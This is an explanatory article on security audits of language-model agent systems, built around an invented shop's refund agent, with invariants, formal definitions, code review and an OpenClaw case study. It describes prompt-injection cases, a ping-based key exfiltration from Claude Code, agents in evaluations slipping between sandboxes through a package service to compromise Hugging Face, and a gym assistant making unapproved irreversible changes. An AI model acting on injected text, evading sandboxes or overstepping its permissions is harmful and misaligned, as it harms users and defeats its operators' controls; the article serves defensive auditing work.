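# Security audits of LLM-based agent systems: stating invariants, finding violations and verifying fixes

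## What a security audit of an agent system examines

An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions over several steps, such as reading a support ticket, looking up the order and paying a refund. A security audit of an agent system examines that software. The auditors write down what must always be true of the system, for example that no customer can see another customer's orders. They then read the code and attack the running system to learn whether this holds even when somebody deceives the model or the model makes a mistake.

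Much of the method for auditing agent systems is older than language models. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to handle agents within their existing cyber security frameworks because AI systems are IT systems. The unfamiliar part is a language model that chooses the program's next action by predicting text. Anyone who can get text into the model's input can influence that choice.

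### The path of one request

In an invented example, an online shop runs a customer-support agent with three tools, one each for looking up orders, issuing refunds and sending emails. A customer, Ana, writes that her kettle arrived broken and attaches the courier's delivery note.

Ana's message first reaches the harness, the ordinary code around the model that builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and holds the permissions and credentials. The harness combines the shop's standing instructions, descriptions of the three tools, the conversation so far, Ana's message and the text of her attachment into a single sequence of tokens (short fragments of text), which it passes to the model. The model then adds tokens to the sequence. These may form a sentence for Ana or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something, in this case to look up order 4417.

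So far nothing has happened outside the model, because a tool call is only text and the model has no password, bank account or network connection of its own. The harness parses the text, applies whatever checks the shop's programmers wrote, and queries the order database with the shop's credentials. It appends the order record to the input and calls the model again. The model then emits a refund request for £39, and the harness sends it under the shop's key to the payment company, which issues the refund. The harness adds the confirmation to the input, and on the third call the model writes Ana her reply. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole field as models that act for people by calling tools repeatedly in a loop.

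Untrusted text enters this loop at more places than the chat window. Ana wrote the message, but a courier, or someone posing as one, wrote the attachment. The order record may include a delivery note that a customer typed months ago. If the agent keeps a memory between conversations, text from an old ticket can resurface in a new one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI companies, discusses this risk at some length. The system's authority comes instead from the database login, the payment key and the mail account, all of which the harness holds.

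An auditor focuses on the points where a model's text output leads to actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA, three American universities and two security firms, calls this the action boundary. It consists of the interfaces through which an agent reads or changes protected resources, including files, commands, network traffic and stored state. In Ana's case, the boundary consists of three functions.

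### The basic terms

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. For example, the delivery note might contain a line in white type telling the assistant to refund Ana's last ten orders. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a candidate who hides text in his CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve him for interview. The Forum's brief calls the attack direct injection when the attacker types the text into the system, and indirect injection when the text is in a document, web page or tool result. NIST, the US standards institute, uses "agent hijacking" for indirect injection that causes an agent to take harmful actions.

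David C's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, and the comparison explains why auditors do not expect a complete fix. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass data in a way that the database can never interpret as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it predicts the next token from a single sequence, and a label such as "the following is only data" is just more tokens in that sequence. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

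A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties trusted to different degrees. The delivery note crosses one when the harness copies it into the model's input. The refund request crosses another on its way to the payment key, and ordinary code can still refuse the request at that boundary.

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. If Ana quotes a stranger's order number and the agent uses the shop's key to refund that order to her, the agent is a confused deputy, since Ana could not have made the payment herself. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a more damaging case, in which a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits its privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look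 legitimate because every action carries the agent's identity. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, but the harness around the model holds the key, and a programmer can make the harness compare the owner of the order with the sender of the ticket.

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, processes and network hosts running code can reach. If the shop added a tool that runs scripts on spreadsheets, a sandbox could let each script read one uploaded file and block all network connections. This would limit the damage from the injection, though it would not stop the injection itself. The Frontier Model Forum points out that malicious text that does little inside a tight sandbox with narrow tools can lead to stolen data when the agent has broad access to the filesystem and stored credentials.

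An invariant is a security statement that must hold in every execution, whatever the model outputs. A finding is a confirmed violation of an invariant, with the path that leads to it. For example, an audit might find that a customer can obtain a refund on another customer's order because the refund tool never checks who owns the order. A transcript in which the model says something foolish is a finding only if it leads to an effect that the system was meant to prevent. Real agent software provides many examples of vulnerabilities. In *A Systematic Taxonomy of Security Vulnerabilities in the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted 190 advisories against a single open-source agent runtime by architectural layer and type of trust violation.

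### Why auditors treat the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as "untrusted", meaning that the security argument must hold across models, just as an operating system must withstand arbitrary requests from a hostile program. The paper neither assumes nor rules out that the model is misaligned or contains a hidden backdoor. A forbidden request that the harness blocks is therefore not a violation.

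The rule also covers cases with no attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that a customer was using to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The model's developer would care whether the cause was an injection, a misreading or over-eager pursuit of the goal, but an auditor of the booking system would start from the fact that one customer's assistant could remove another customer from the list.

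Suppose the invented shop sends its agent 1,000 malicious tickets and the model refuses 990. That 99% refusal rate applies only to the model version, instructions and attacks tested. An attacker can choose new inputs and keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 tickets would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Assuming independence understates the risk, because a real attacker learns from each refusal. Christodorescu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the position paper, make the same point about any check that is right 99% of the time, and add that nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy correctly.

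"The harness cannot refund an order to anyone but its owner" is a claim about code. It is true if every path to the payment key goes through a check that compares two customer numbers, and the model's output cannot change the result. Auditors can support the claim by tracing those paths, and a single counterexample disproves it. The claim still holds if the model is replaced, but it depends on the rule being right, the check working, and no request bypassing the check.

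*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) shows how strict this standard is by applying James Anderson's old criteria for a reference monitor, the mechanism that checks every access to a resource. Such a mechanism must run on every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. A rule in the system prompt ("never refund a stranger's order") meets none of these criteria, because it is part of the same input that the attacker helps write. A second model that judges the first one's actions does better, but an attacker can target it too, because its input includes the text of those actions. The Australian guidance nonetheless recommends a secondary agent that validates new tasks against policy. This is sensible as one layer among several and probably reduces the number of successful attacks, but an auditor cannot rely on it to enforce an invariant.

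Auditors check claims that an agent system cannot do something because such claims sometimes turn out to be false. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes eleven real attacks, including one on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code required human approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not for ping. Malicious text in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and send them out in the domain-name lookups that ping performs.

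The hardest case for the systems view is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, running with some model-level safeguards off, used a shared package service to pass messages between separately sandboxed runs and get around network restrictions, and went on to compromise Hugging Face's infrastructure. The position paper attributes this to incomplete mediation, since OpenAI had restricted direct connections but the package service could still make outbound requests on the agents' behalf. The incident could also be read as evidence that no harness will hold a sufficiently capable model. The paper's diagnosis is convincing, but it is much easier to make after the incident, and the paper concedes that containment is difficult to validate where it depends on large, general-purpose services. An audit should therefore cover shared services, even those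 that seem routine.

### Audits and other assessments

People use the word "audit" loosely. OpenClaw's built-in "security audit", for example, is a useful automated scan. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw threat model MAESTRO framework analysis*, it flags things such as credential directories that every user of the machine can read. The table shows what each kind of assessment usually involves, though actual contracts vary.

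| Assessment | Scope | Access to code | Output | What a clean result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | Stated invariants of one version of the system | Full source and configuration, plus a running copy | Findings, each with its path, and a review of the fixes | The auditors found no violation of those invariants in that version |
| Red-team exercise | An organisation's missions and processes, often including its staff | Usually only what an attacker could obtain | An account of how far the team got and who noticed | This team did not reach its goal in the time it had |
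| Bug bounty | Whatever the owner lists as eligible | None, unless the code is public | Separate reports from outside researchers | Nobody reported anything; perhaps nobody looked |
| Automated scan | Patterns that the tool's rules describe | Depends on the tool | A list of matches for a person to sort | No rule matched |
| Compliance review | Controls that a standard names | Seldom; reviewers read policies, records and settings | A certificate or a list of gaps | The required controls exist, with evidence |

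The missing ownership check in the invented shop shows how an audit differs from other assessments. An auditor who has written "refunds go only to the owner of the order" reads the refund function and sees that nothing enforces this rule. A red team may find the flaw, or it may get a password by telephoning a support clerk and never need the flaw. Either route would fit NIST's glossary entry *red team exercise*, which describes a simulated attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. A bounty hunter might find the flaw by chance and report only the path he used. A generic scanner has no rule about who owns an order. A compliance reviewer confirms that the shop has an access-control policy without finding the flaw.

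Penetration tests are hard to place among these. NIST's *penetration testing* entry includes one definition in which assessors work from all available documentation, including source code, and another in which they mimic real attackers. A test of the first kind is an audit if it checks the system against written invariants.

Compliance frameworks are still useful for the infrastructure an agent runs on, and the Frontier Model Forum lists ISO/IEC 27001 and several NIST publications as relevant to it. The Forum also notes that NIST's Cybersecurity Framework first appeared in 2014 and wasn't designed with the capabilities of current agents in mind. A certificate under such a framework may therefore be accurate without covering what the agent itself does, such as how it handles a customer's refund.

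### Who can repair what

A finding has to reach someone who can change the faulty part, and in agent systems several companies control different parts. The Frontier Model Forum's brief of June 2026 divides responsibility for security among five groups, including the following four. Model developers anticipate how others will deploy their models and keep improving defences against prompt injection, poisoned memory and unsafe tool use. Deployers, who serve the agent to its users, have the deterministic controls: sandboxes, least-privilege access (only the permissions the task needs), monitoring, validation of inputs and outputs, and logs. Third parties, such as the merchants and websites that agents visit, may be able to detect the scope of an agent's authority. Users decide what to use an agent for and which permissions to grant or revoke.

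The brief devotes only one sentence to the remaining group, the providers of tools and harnesses, defining them as suppliers but assigning them no tasks. This omission is odd because the brief also calls the harness a natural control point for monitoring, verification, logging and enforcement. The Australian Signals Directorate instead divides the work by stage, among groups that can include harness providers. Its advice on design is for developers, its advice on development is for developers and vendors, and its advice on deployment and operation is for vendors and operators.

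In the invented shop, the model's developer could train the next version to be less likely to act on tickets that quote strange order numbers, which would make the attack succeed less often. The harness provider could attach the signed-in customer's identity to every tool call, in a field the model cannot write to. The shop's refund function could then compare that identity with the order's owner, and the shop could ask the payment company for a key that permits refunds only up to a fixed amount. The comparison closes the finding, but if the harness does not supply the identity field, the shop has to find another trustworthy source for the customer's identity or switch refunds off until the provider's next release.

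## Stating the trust model and the invariants

Before auditors can look for violations, somebody has to write down the invariants, which state what must never happen. The auditors derive these from a trust model, which states who and what the system trusts, and what it trusts them with. When the owner has neither document, as is often the case, the auditors draft both from the code and conversations with staff, and the owner corrects the drafts.

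The invented shop's support agent now has more work. It reads tickets, looks up customer records, runs scripts on attached spreadsheets, sends replies, and issues refunds that Ben, a staff member, has approved.

### Listing assets, parties and effects

An asset is anything whose loss would harm someone. The shop's assets include the customer records, refund money, payment key, database login and the ability to send email in the shop's name. They also include the agent's standing instructions and the approval rules. People tend to forget these because they contain no secrets, but anyone who can change them controls how the agent handles every later ticket.

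The next step is to list the parties, because the trust boundaries run between them. Ana and the other customers trust the shop but have no reason to trust one another. Couriers and suppliers write text that ends up in tickets, and the shop trusts them with nothing. Ben may approve refunds but may not change the approval rules, which belong to the administrators. The company that runs the model receives every prompt, and the payment company receives every refund. The model is also a party, and the shop trusts it with no decision about permissions.

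This list will be too short if it covers only the people who might open a saved transcript. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) describes an incognito mode in the August 2026 release of OpenClaw, the open-source agent software. OpenClaw keeps an incognito conversation in memory, doesn't save the usual transcript to disk, and loses the conversation at restart. But the model provider still receives every message, and tools can still write files and contact outside services. The operator of the Gateway, the OpenClaw process that authenticates callers and routes their messages, can also watch the conversation live.

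The auditors then list every effect the agent can have, working from the harness code, where the programmers register tools and load credentials. The system prompt is a poor guide, since it describes only what the shop wants the agent to do. Some effects don't look like actions at all, such as a line in a log or a note in the agent's memory. For each effect the auditors write who may cause it, under what condition, and where the code enforces that condition. The last of these is the enforcement point, the place in the code that checks the invariant before an action takes effect. For the invented shop, the first draft might look like this:

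| Effect | Who may cause it | Condition | Enforcement point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a customer record | That customer; support staff | The signed-in customer owns the record, or the staff member is handling the ticket | Record lookup function |
| Send a reply | The customer who opened the ticket; support staff | The address is the one on the customer's account | Mail function |
| Issue a refund | The owner of the order, with Ben's approval | Every detail matches an approval that nobody has used yet | Refund function, just before it calls the payment company |
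| Run a script | The customer who opened the ticket; support staff | The script writes only in its workspace and connects only to listed hosts | Sandbox |
| Change permissions, approval rules or instructions | Administrators | The administrator has signed in to the settings page | Settings page |
| Save a note in the agent's memory | Nobody has decided | None | None |

The bottom row shows why the exercise is useful. A programmer added the memory so that the agent could remember customers' preferences, and nobody asked who should be able to write to it. This isn't a finding yet, because there is no rule to violate, but the auditors can now put that question to the owner.

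Existing threat analyses can supply some of the rows. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance gives each OpenClaw threat a severity, a location in the code and a mitigation. In one entry, an attacker gradually shifts the agent's premises over many messages. The entry lists the session-handling code as the location, and its mitigations include periodic summaries that remove older context. An auditor can use the location directly. The summaries make the attack harder, but they are not an invariant that an execution could violate, so the auditor still has to decide which effects the manipulated agent must never have.

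### From goals to invariants

A usable invariant names the effect, the party and the condition precisely enough that two auditors reading the same log would agree on whether the execution broke it. "The agent is safe" is useless to an auditor because people can disagree about which executions would make it false. "The agent resists prompt injection" is little better because it describes a tendency of the model, and resistance comes in degrees. "The agent asks for approval before risky actions" sounds more concrete but doesn't specify who decides what is risky. If the model decides, an attacker can manipulate it into classifying a refund as routine.

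In *AI Invariants Part 1*, Chris and Rich (2026) use an example from cloud computing to show how to turn a goal into a rule. A company's goal is to have its ranges of network addresses "properly managed". The corresponding rule is that only the network team can create virtual private clouds, the isolated networks that use those addresses. The company then finds an enforcement point, an Amazon Web Services policy that denies the operation to everyone outside the network team's role.

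They also insist that an invariant must have no exceptions. Suppose the shop's manager wants to send a goodwill payment to a customer who has lost her order number. An exception that lets managers skip the ownership check would create a second path to the payment key, and an attacker would look for it. The shop can instead define goodwill payments as a separate effect, with its own limit and approver and the same final check.

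Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, derives invariants from the policy rules and the preconditions of each process in a structured description of the agents' field, such as healthcare billing. For each policy rule, Sterling also lists the parts of the system's state that the rule refers to, which he calls its state footprint. An auditor can use state footprints without the rest of the method. For example, a rule about refunds refers to the order, the approval and the record of past payments, so any code that writes to one of those three can break the rule, even if it never touches the payment key.

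The table and the shop's policies lead to five invariants:

- I1: The person an action runs for has permission for that action at the moment it runs.
- I2: Every refund that the harness executes is exactly the one that Ben approved, and it executes once.
- I3: A customer's record reaches only that customer and authorised staff.
- I4: Scripts write only in the workspace and connect only to listed hosts.
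- I5: Ticket text cannot change permissions, approval rules or stored instructions.

### I1 as a formula

Let x stand for everything that enters the system from outside the model, including tickets, attachments, stored records and Ben's decisions. Let m be the sequence of texts that the model returns, and let s be the timing, such as the order in which simultaneous requests arrive and which calls fail and run again. Together with the harness code, these three fix one execution, run(x, m, s). I1 is then:

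∀x ∀m ∀s ∀a ∈ actions(run(x, m, s)): permitted(person(a), a, state(a))

Whatever the outside inputs, the sequence of model outputs and the timing, every action the system takes is one that the person it is acting for may take, given the permissions and records at the moment the action takes effect.

The formula contains no probabilities. The variable m ranges over every possible sequence of texts, including ones that no existing model would write. Auditors can't test infinitely many sequences, so they support I1 by tracing the code paths that lead to each effect.

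The harness must set person(a) from the customer's login. If it read the name from a field in the tool call, the model could write the name of the order's real owner and every check would pass. Some actions have no obvious person, such as compiling a summary overnight. The shop has to give such jobs their own identity with narrow permissions, since otherwise they tend to run with all the harness's permissions.

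The argument state(a) covers changes that happen while a request waits. Ben might request a customer's record through the agent on Monday and move to another department on Tuesday. If the lookup runs on Wednesday, I1 requires the harness to check Ben's permissions as of Wednesday.

Sterling's main theorem covers a similar range of cases. In his architecture, Agentic Redux, the agents only propose changes, and a central component (the meta-agent) checks each proposal against a list of invariants before the proposal takes effect. The theorem guarantees that the invariants hold whatever the agents propose and however their actions are scheduled. Scheduling matters because actions that are harmless separately can cause harm when combined. In Sterling's example, two agents share a budget of $100,000, and each sees only its own part of the state. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, each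 deciding correctly on what it sees, and together they exceed the budget by $5,000. The theorem applies to a mathematical model of the architecture, and Sterling recommends an extra layer of monitoring because real software has bugs.

A harness that refused every request would satisfy I1. In computer science terms, I1 is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. Ana's ability to get a refund for a broken kettle is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. The shop should test for it separately, particularly after a fix that adds new refusals.

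### Approvals, scripts and stored instructions

I2 also concerns a single execution. Each refund must correspond to an earlier approval with the same order, amount, currency and destination account, and no two refunds may correspond to the same approval. The second requirement covers the ordinary case where the payment company's response is lost and the harness resends the request.

"Exactly the one approved" is harder to define for actions more complex than a refund. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes shell command approvals that bind the exact request, plus any local files the command names directly, on a best-effort basis. These approvals do not cover every way a language runtime may load more code, so a library can change after a person approves the script that loads it, even if the script's text stays the same. OpenClaw's notes for the August 2026 release also list a ledger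 of standing grants, with configurable terms and a way to revoke them. A standing grant permits actions the approver hasn't seen, so instead of "once", its invariant would have to name the kind of action, the limit and the grant's end date.

I4 needs a list of the processes it covers, because "Scripts run in a sandbox" could be true of most scripts but not of the one that matters. When an operator turns on OpenClaw's sandbox, tools run inside it unless the operator has marked them as elevated. The Gateway process stays on the host machine.

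OpenClaw has had a flaw of the kind I5 forbids. The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) concerns a tool that lets the agent change the Gateway's configuration. A guard blocked changes to a hand-maintained list of protected settings, but the list didn't keep up as the configuration grew. An injected instruction could therefore make the model alter settings for command execution, network proxies or credential forwarding, and the changes could survive a restart. The maintainers replaced the list with a short list of permitted settings, so the guard now blocks changes to any new setting unless someone adds it to the list.

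The wording of an invariant can have the same weakness. I5 lists three protected things, and a programmer might reasonably doubt whether the agent's memory or a reply template counts as a stored instruction. The auditors can remove that doubt by listing what a ticket session may write, perhaps only the ticket's status and notes, and treating any other write as a violation. OpenClaw's repaired guard still lets the agent change some prompt and model settings. In the invented shop, changing the prompt settings would violate I5 because they are stored instructions.

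### Why I3 needs a comparison of two runs

The harness violates a literal reading of I3 whenever it sends a customer's record to the company that runs the model. The trust model has to name that company as a processor acting for the shop so that I3 permits the transfer. The obvious way to check I3 is then to search everything Ana receives for pieces of other people's records.

This works when the agent pastes another customer's address into a reply, but it fails when the agent summarises. Suppose the harness has put the record of another customer, Carol, into the same model input as Ana's ticket. The agent might tell Ana that "a neighbour of yours had the same problem", which repeats no field of Carol's record but still reveals something about her. It might also tell Ana that her refund will take four days, and nobody can tell from that sentence alone whether the number depended on Carol's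 record.

If a second run differs only in Carol's record and Ana sees something different, information about Carol has reached Ana. If what Ana sees stays the same for every possible change to Carol's record, she has learned nothing about it. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced this idea as noninterference in their 1982 paper *Security Policies and Security Models*. In their definition, one group of users does not interfere with another if the first group's commands have no effect on what the second group can see. The version here compares two values of a record instead of two sets of commands.

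I1 could treat the model's output as an arbitrary sequence of texts. That would be a mistake here, because using the same sequence in both runs would assume that the model ignores Carol's record, which is the very thing in question. The model has to be an arbitrary function f from its input to its output, with the same f in both runs:

∀f ∀s ∀x ∀x′: if x and x′ differ only in Carol's record, then view(Ana, run(x, f, s)) = view(Ana, run(x′, f, s))

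Real models also choose at random among likely words. The formula can account for this by treating the random numbers as part of the outside input and keeping them the same in both runs.

Under this formula, if Carol's record enters a model input that affects Ana's reply, some f will leak it, for instance by opening with "Hello" when Carol has an unpaid bill and "Hi" when she doesn't. A filter that looks for names and addresses would miss this. So as long as the model writes free text to Ana, the harness can guarantee I3 only by keeping other customers' records out of every input that can influence what she sees. Auditors can check this rule in code. The rule must also cover indirect routes, such as a memory note from Carol's ticket or a file that a script left in a shared workspace.

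Strict noninterference also forbids the agent from telling customers that about 4% of these kettles arrive broken, because that figure depends on Carol's ticket. If the shop wants to allow this, it can specify exactly what it releases, such as each product's fault rate to the nearest whole per cent, over at least 100 orders. The formula then compares only pairs of runs in which the released figures are equal. Ordinary code must calculate the figure from the orders, because a model that read the individual tickets could encode other information in its answer.

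Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider later called requirements of this sort hyperproperties, meaning that they concern sets of executions rather than single executions. An auditor can therefore prove a violation of I2 from the log of a single run, but often cannot prove an indirect violation of I3 that way.

### Whether an unpredictable model leaves anything to verify

QuillAudits' *Auditing software when the software has a brain* (2026) states a common doubt about this approach. The company audits smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), and its methods rely on the same input always producing the same output. When a language model decides which transactions to sign, the same market conditions can lead to different decisions, so QuillAudits concludes there is "no canonical behavior to verify against".

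The model's decisions are unpredictable, but I1 to I5 limit what can follow from them without predicting them. Chris and Rich point out that people are unpredictable users of tools too, and that companies have managed to write invariants for them. A bank can stop a cashier from opening the vault alone without knowing what she will do next. For the same reason, Chris and Rich place the controls in the harness and refuse to count a classifier that relies on a language model as an invariant. They describe the harness as deterministic, which is slightly too generous because requests can overlap and networks can fail. This is why the formula for I1 includes s.

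QuillAudits recommends much the same design, in which a policy engine made of ordinary code checks every transaction before the wallet signs it. Its example engine approves a transaction if the destination is on a list, the session's total spending stays under a cap, and the price hasn't moved too far. It then adds the transaction's value to the running total. The code never checks that the value is positive. If a model proposed a payment of −1,000 to a listed destination, the payment would pass the cap check and lower the running total by 1,000. Even if the wallet then rejected the payment, the session could later spend 1,000 more than the cap allows, unless code elsewhere caught the negative number. A tester who considered only plausible model behaviour might never try a negative payment, but "for every m" includes it.

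Part of the objection still holds, because an agent can cause a loss without breaking an invariant of the kind in this section. In another of QuillAudits' examples, an attacker arranges market conditions so that accurate prices form a misleading pattern, and the agent takes a large position because of it. The destination could be on the list and the amount under the cap. In the shop, Ana might describe a kettle that she broke herself and receive a refund that Ben properly approved. The owner can limit the loss by lowering the caps, or measure how often the agent decides badly. That measurement is separate from an audit and gives a rate instead of a guarantee.

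### Invariants that are enforced but wrong

Perfectly checking the wrong rule can do real damage, because it gives everyone confidence in the system. Sterling excludes this problem from his guarantee. His theorem takes the invariants as given, and his system will enforce an invariant even if it does not reflect the actual policy.

I4, for example, limits where scripts write and which hosts they contact, but not what they read. If a script could read the payment key, it could copy the key into the workspace, which I4 permits, and the agent could then attach the file to a reply. I3 wouldn't prevent this either, because a payment key is not a customer's record. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) warns that an OpenClaw agent by default inherits the privileges of the account that installed it. Without the sandbox, it can read any file open to that account, including the API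 keys and login tokens that OpenClaw stores. The shop should add to I4 that scripts read only the workspace and the files attached to the ticket.

The gym-booking assistant in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance suggests that an invariant can also be too weak. The rule "only signed-in members can change the waiting list" might have held throughout, since the assistant was acting for a member. The gym needed a rule that members can remove only themselves from the list.

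Auditors can catch many such errors by assuming that every invariant holds and trying to describe how somebody could still lose each asset. It also helps to ask the person who owns the business rule for examples of what it should allow and what it should forbid. Ben may know that husbands and wives often write in about each other's orders, and the programmers may not. Sterling has a human expert describe the field and reports that language models are good at deriving invariants from the description. This is his own experience and not a measurement, so a shop that used a model for this step would still need a person to review the result.

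None of this proves that the list of invariants is complete, but the auditors can at least print it at the front of their report, where a reader who knows the business can object to it.

### OpenClaw's trust model and its defaults

Whoever writes the trust model can classify a real danger as expected behaviour. OpenClaw's maintainers face this accusation, and both sides of the dispute have a good case.

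OpenClaw supports one trust boundary per Gateway, meaning a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority. Several common complaints are therefore not vulnerabilities, and the maintainers close them without action. These include reports of prompt injection that doesn't bypass a policy, a login or the sandbox, and reports that one user can read another's sessions on a shared Gateway. By default, any agent that has tools and runs outside the sandbox can read and search every other agent's sessions, including other users' transcripts. Commands on the host machine run without approval prompts, which the documentation describes as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself".

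OpenClaw's founder defends the document, a file called SECURITY.md, as "a triage tool, not a magical sandbox". The maintainers had received hundreds of invalid reports, some of which showed only that an agent could run commands when it had permission to do so. They needed a written boundary to separate these from real flaws, and they fixed real flaws too, including authentication bugs and sandbox bypasses. The founder also objects to *Agents of Chaos*, a paper from early 2026 in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He says the researchers disabled the guardrails, gave the agents broad shell access, used no sandbox, and then presented the failures as what ordinary users would get.

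The configuration advisory supports the maintainers. They rated the report as high severity even though only the owner could reach the vulnerable tool and owners may change their own settings. Their reason was that OpenClaw's trust model does not treat the LLM as a trusted party.

The case against OpenClaw concerns its default settings more than its definitions. Even with one trusted person per agent, text from strangers reaches the agent through that person's inbox and browser. OpenClaw's own security programme lists instructions hidden in emails and web pages, and damage from overly permissive settings, among attack patterns already documented. By default, the sandbox is off and there are no approval prompts, so such an instruction could lead straight to a command on the user's computer. The maintainers' rules would still put a report of this attack in the category they close, because the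 attacker would not have bypassed any safeguard. The founder's complaint about *Agents of Chaos* is also weaker, because at least the missing sandbox is a default.

OpenClaw's intended use has also grown. Earlier guidance described a personal assistant for a single user, while newer guidance allows for teams and group chats. The August 2026 release added shared cloud sessions, in which an owner decides whether a colleague may read, suggest changes, work in a draft or take part directly. Help Net Security notes that the project's developers do not treat these permissions as a security boundary, although they look like access controls. SiliconANGLE reported "explicit trust boundaries" and "least-privilege controls" among the release's security changes, so a manager who had read only that report might well expect the sharing menu to provide more protection than it does. The release did improve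 one default by making setup stop a network installation that would expose OpenClaw without authentication.

OpenClaw's rules seem reasonable for sorting bug reports. A maintainer has to decide whether the software departs from its design, and a public design makes that decision fairer. But the rules don't settle whether the design is safe enough for a particular user, so an auditor reviews the trust model along with the code. For each item the trust model lists as expected, the auditor asks who bears the loss, whether that person knows, and whether the default installation meets the model's assumptions. If the installation doesn't meet them, the auditor reports a design risk even though no stated invariant has failed.

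Suppose the invented shop had built its support agent on a single OpenClaw Gateway. Customers who are strangers to one another would all write to the same agent, which OpenClaw explicitly does not support. OpenClaw recommends an isolated Gateway for each customer, which is practical for ten companies but hardly for 50,000 shoppers. The shop would therefore have to enforce I1 and I3 in its own code, in front of the order database and the payment key.

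## Reviewing the code against each invariant

To review code against an invariant, auditors list where outside input enters the system and where the system causes an effect. They then trace the paths between these points and look for any that bypass the check enforcing the invariant.

### Tracing the paths to a payment

Entry points are easy to miss. The invented shop's programmers would name the ticket form and the attachments, but input also arrives in the payment company's confirmations, plugin replies and the names of uploaded files. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked what attacker-controlled data crosses each trust boundary in OpenClaw, what privileged operation follows, and which component handles the data in between. In one of the disclosed flaws they studied, the harness copied the name of a workspace folder into the system prompt.

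*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) sorts 470 advisories by the part of the system they concern. Only 11 concern the model's context window, while 119 concern the interface that receives messages from channels and 77 concern the engine that applies the policy on running commands. The counts partly reflect where people looked, but an auditor who followed only the text in the prompt would probably have missed most of these flaws.

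Tracing usually works better backwards. Thousands of lines may handle a ticket, but only a few functions can send a payment, so the auditors search for every use of the payment key and follow the callers from there. In the invented shop they find two callers, here in simplified form:

```python
def refund(session, call):
    order = orders.get(call.order_id)
    if order.owner != session.customer:
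        raise Denied(f"This order belongs to {order.owner_name}")
    approval = approvals.claim(order.id, call.amount,
                               call.currency, call.account)
    if approval is None:
        raise Denied("No unused approval matches")
    try:
        payments.send(approval)
    except Timeout:
        retry_queue.add(approval)

def retry_worker():
    for approval in retry_queue.take_all():
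        payments.send(approval)
```

The first function looks sound. It takes the customer's identity from the login, not from the tool call. The function `claim` finds a matching approval and marks it as used in one database step, so two simultaneous requests cannot both use it. Every path to the payment passes through both checks, so in compiler terms the checks dominate the payment.

The violations are in the retry worker. A timeout means only that the harness received no answer. If the payment company had already paid Ana before the connection dropped, the worker pays her again, which violates I2. The worker also does not repeat any permission check. If the shop froze Ana's account for suspected fraud while the refund waited in the queue, the refund would still go out, which violates I1. Every refund in the queue passed both checks once, so an auditor who asked only whether a check came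 before the refund would have approved this code.

The error message has another flaw. The harness passes errors back to the model so that the model can correct its next call. If Ana quotes the number of Carol's order, the harness refuses the refund but puts Carol's name into the model's input for Ana's ticket, and the model may repeat it. The refusal satisfies I1 but violates I3 because it leaks part of Carol's record.

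Retries and error handling deserve this attention because programmers tend to write them after the main path, when the checks already seem finished. Scheduled jobs deserve it too, because nobody is signed in when they run. A sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts to do part of a task) may receive the harness's default credentials instead of the customer's session. Plugins can add tools that never call the shop's checks, or run code as soon as the harness loads them. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe a loader that runs a plugin's setup code before the permission check.

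### A coverage table

The auditors record what they found for each path and each invariant. Halfway through the review of the invented shop, their table might look like this:

| Path | I1: permission | I2: approved refunds, once | I3: customer records | I4: script limits | I5: stored instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket session | holds | holds | not examined | holds | holds |
| Retry queue | violated | violated | holds | holds | holds |
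| Nightly summary | holds | holds | not examined | holds | not examined |
| Spreadsheet sub-agent | holds | holds | holds | not examined | holds |
| Courier plugin | not examined | not examined | not examined | not examined | not examined |
| Error handling | holds | holds | violated | holds | holds |

"Holds" means the auditors traced the path in one version of the code and found either a working check or no route to the effect. For example, the nightly summary uses a read-only login that cannot reach the payment key. The auditors should note the file, line and version next to each "holds" so that someone else can repeat the work.

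A cell can be marked "not examined" for several reasons. The courier supplies its plugin without source code. For the ticket session, the auditors are still waiting for the owner's decision about the agent's memory. Leaving these cells empty would be a mistake, because a hurried reader would assume that the auditors had checked and found no violations.

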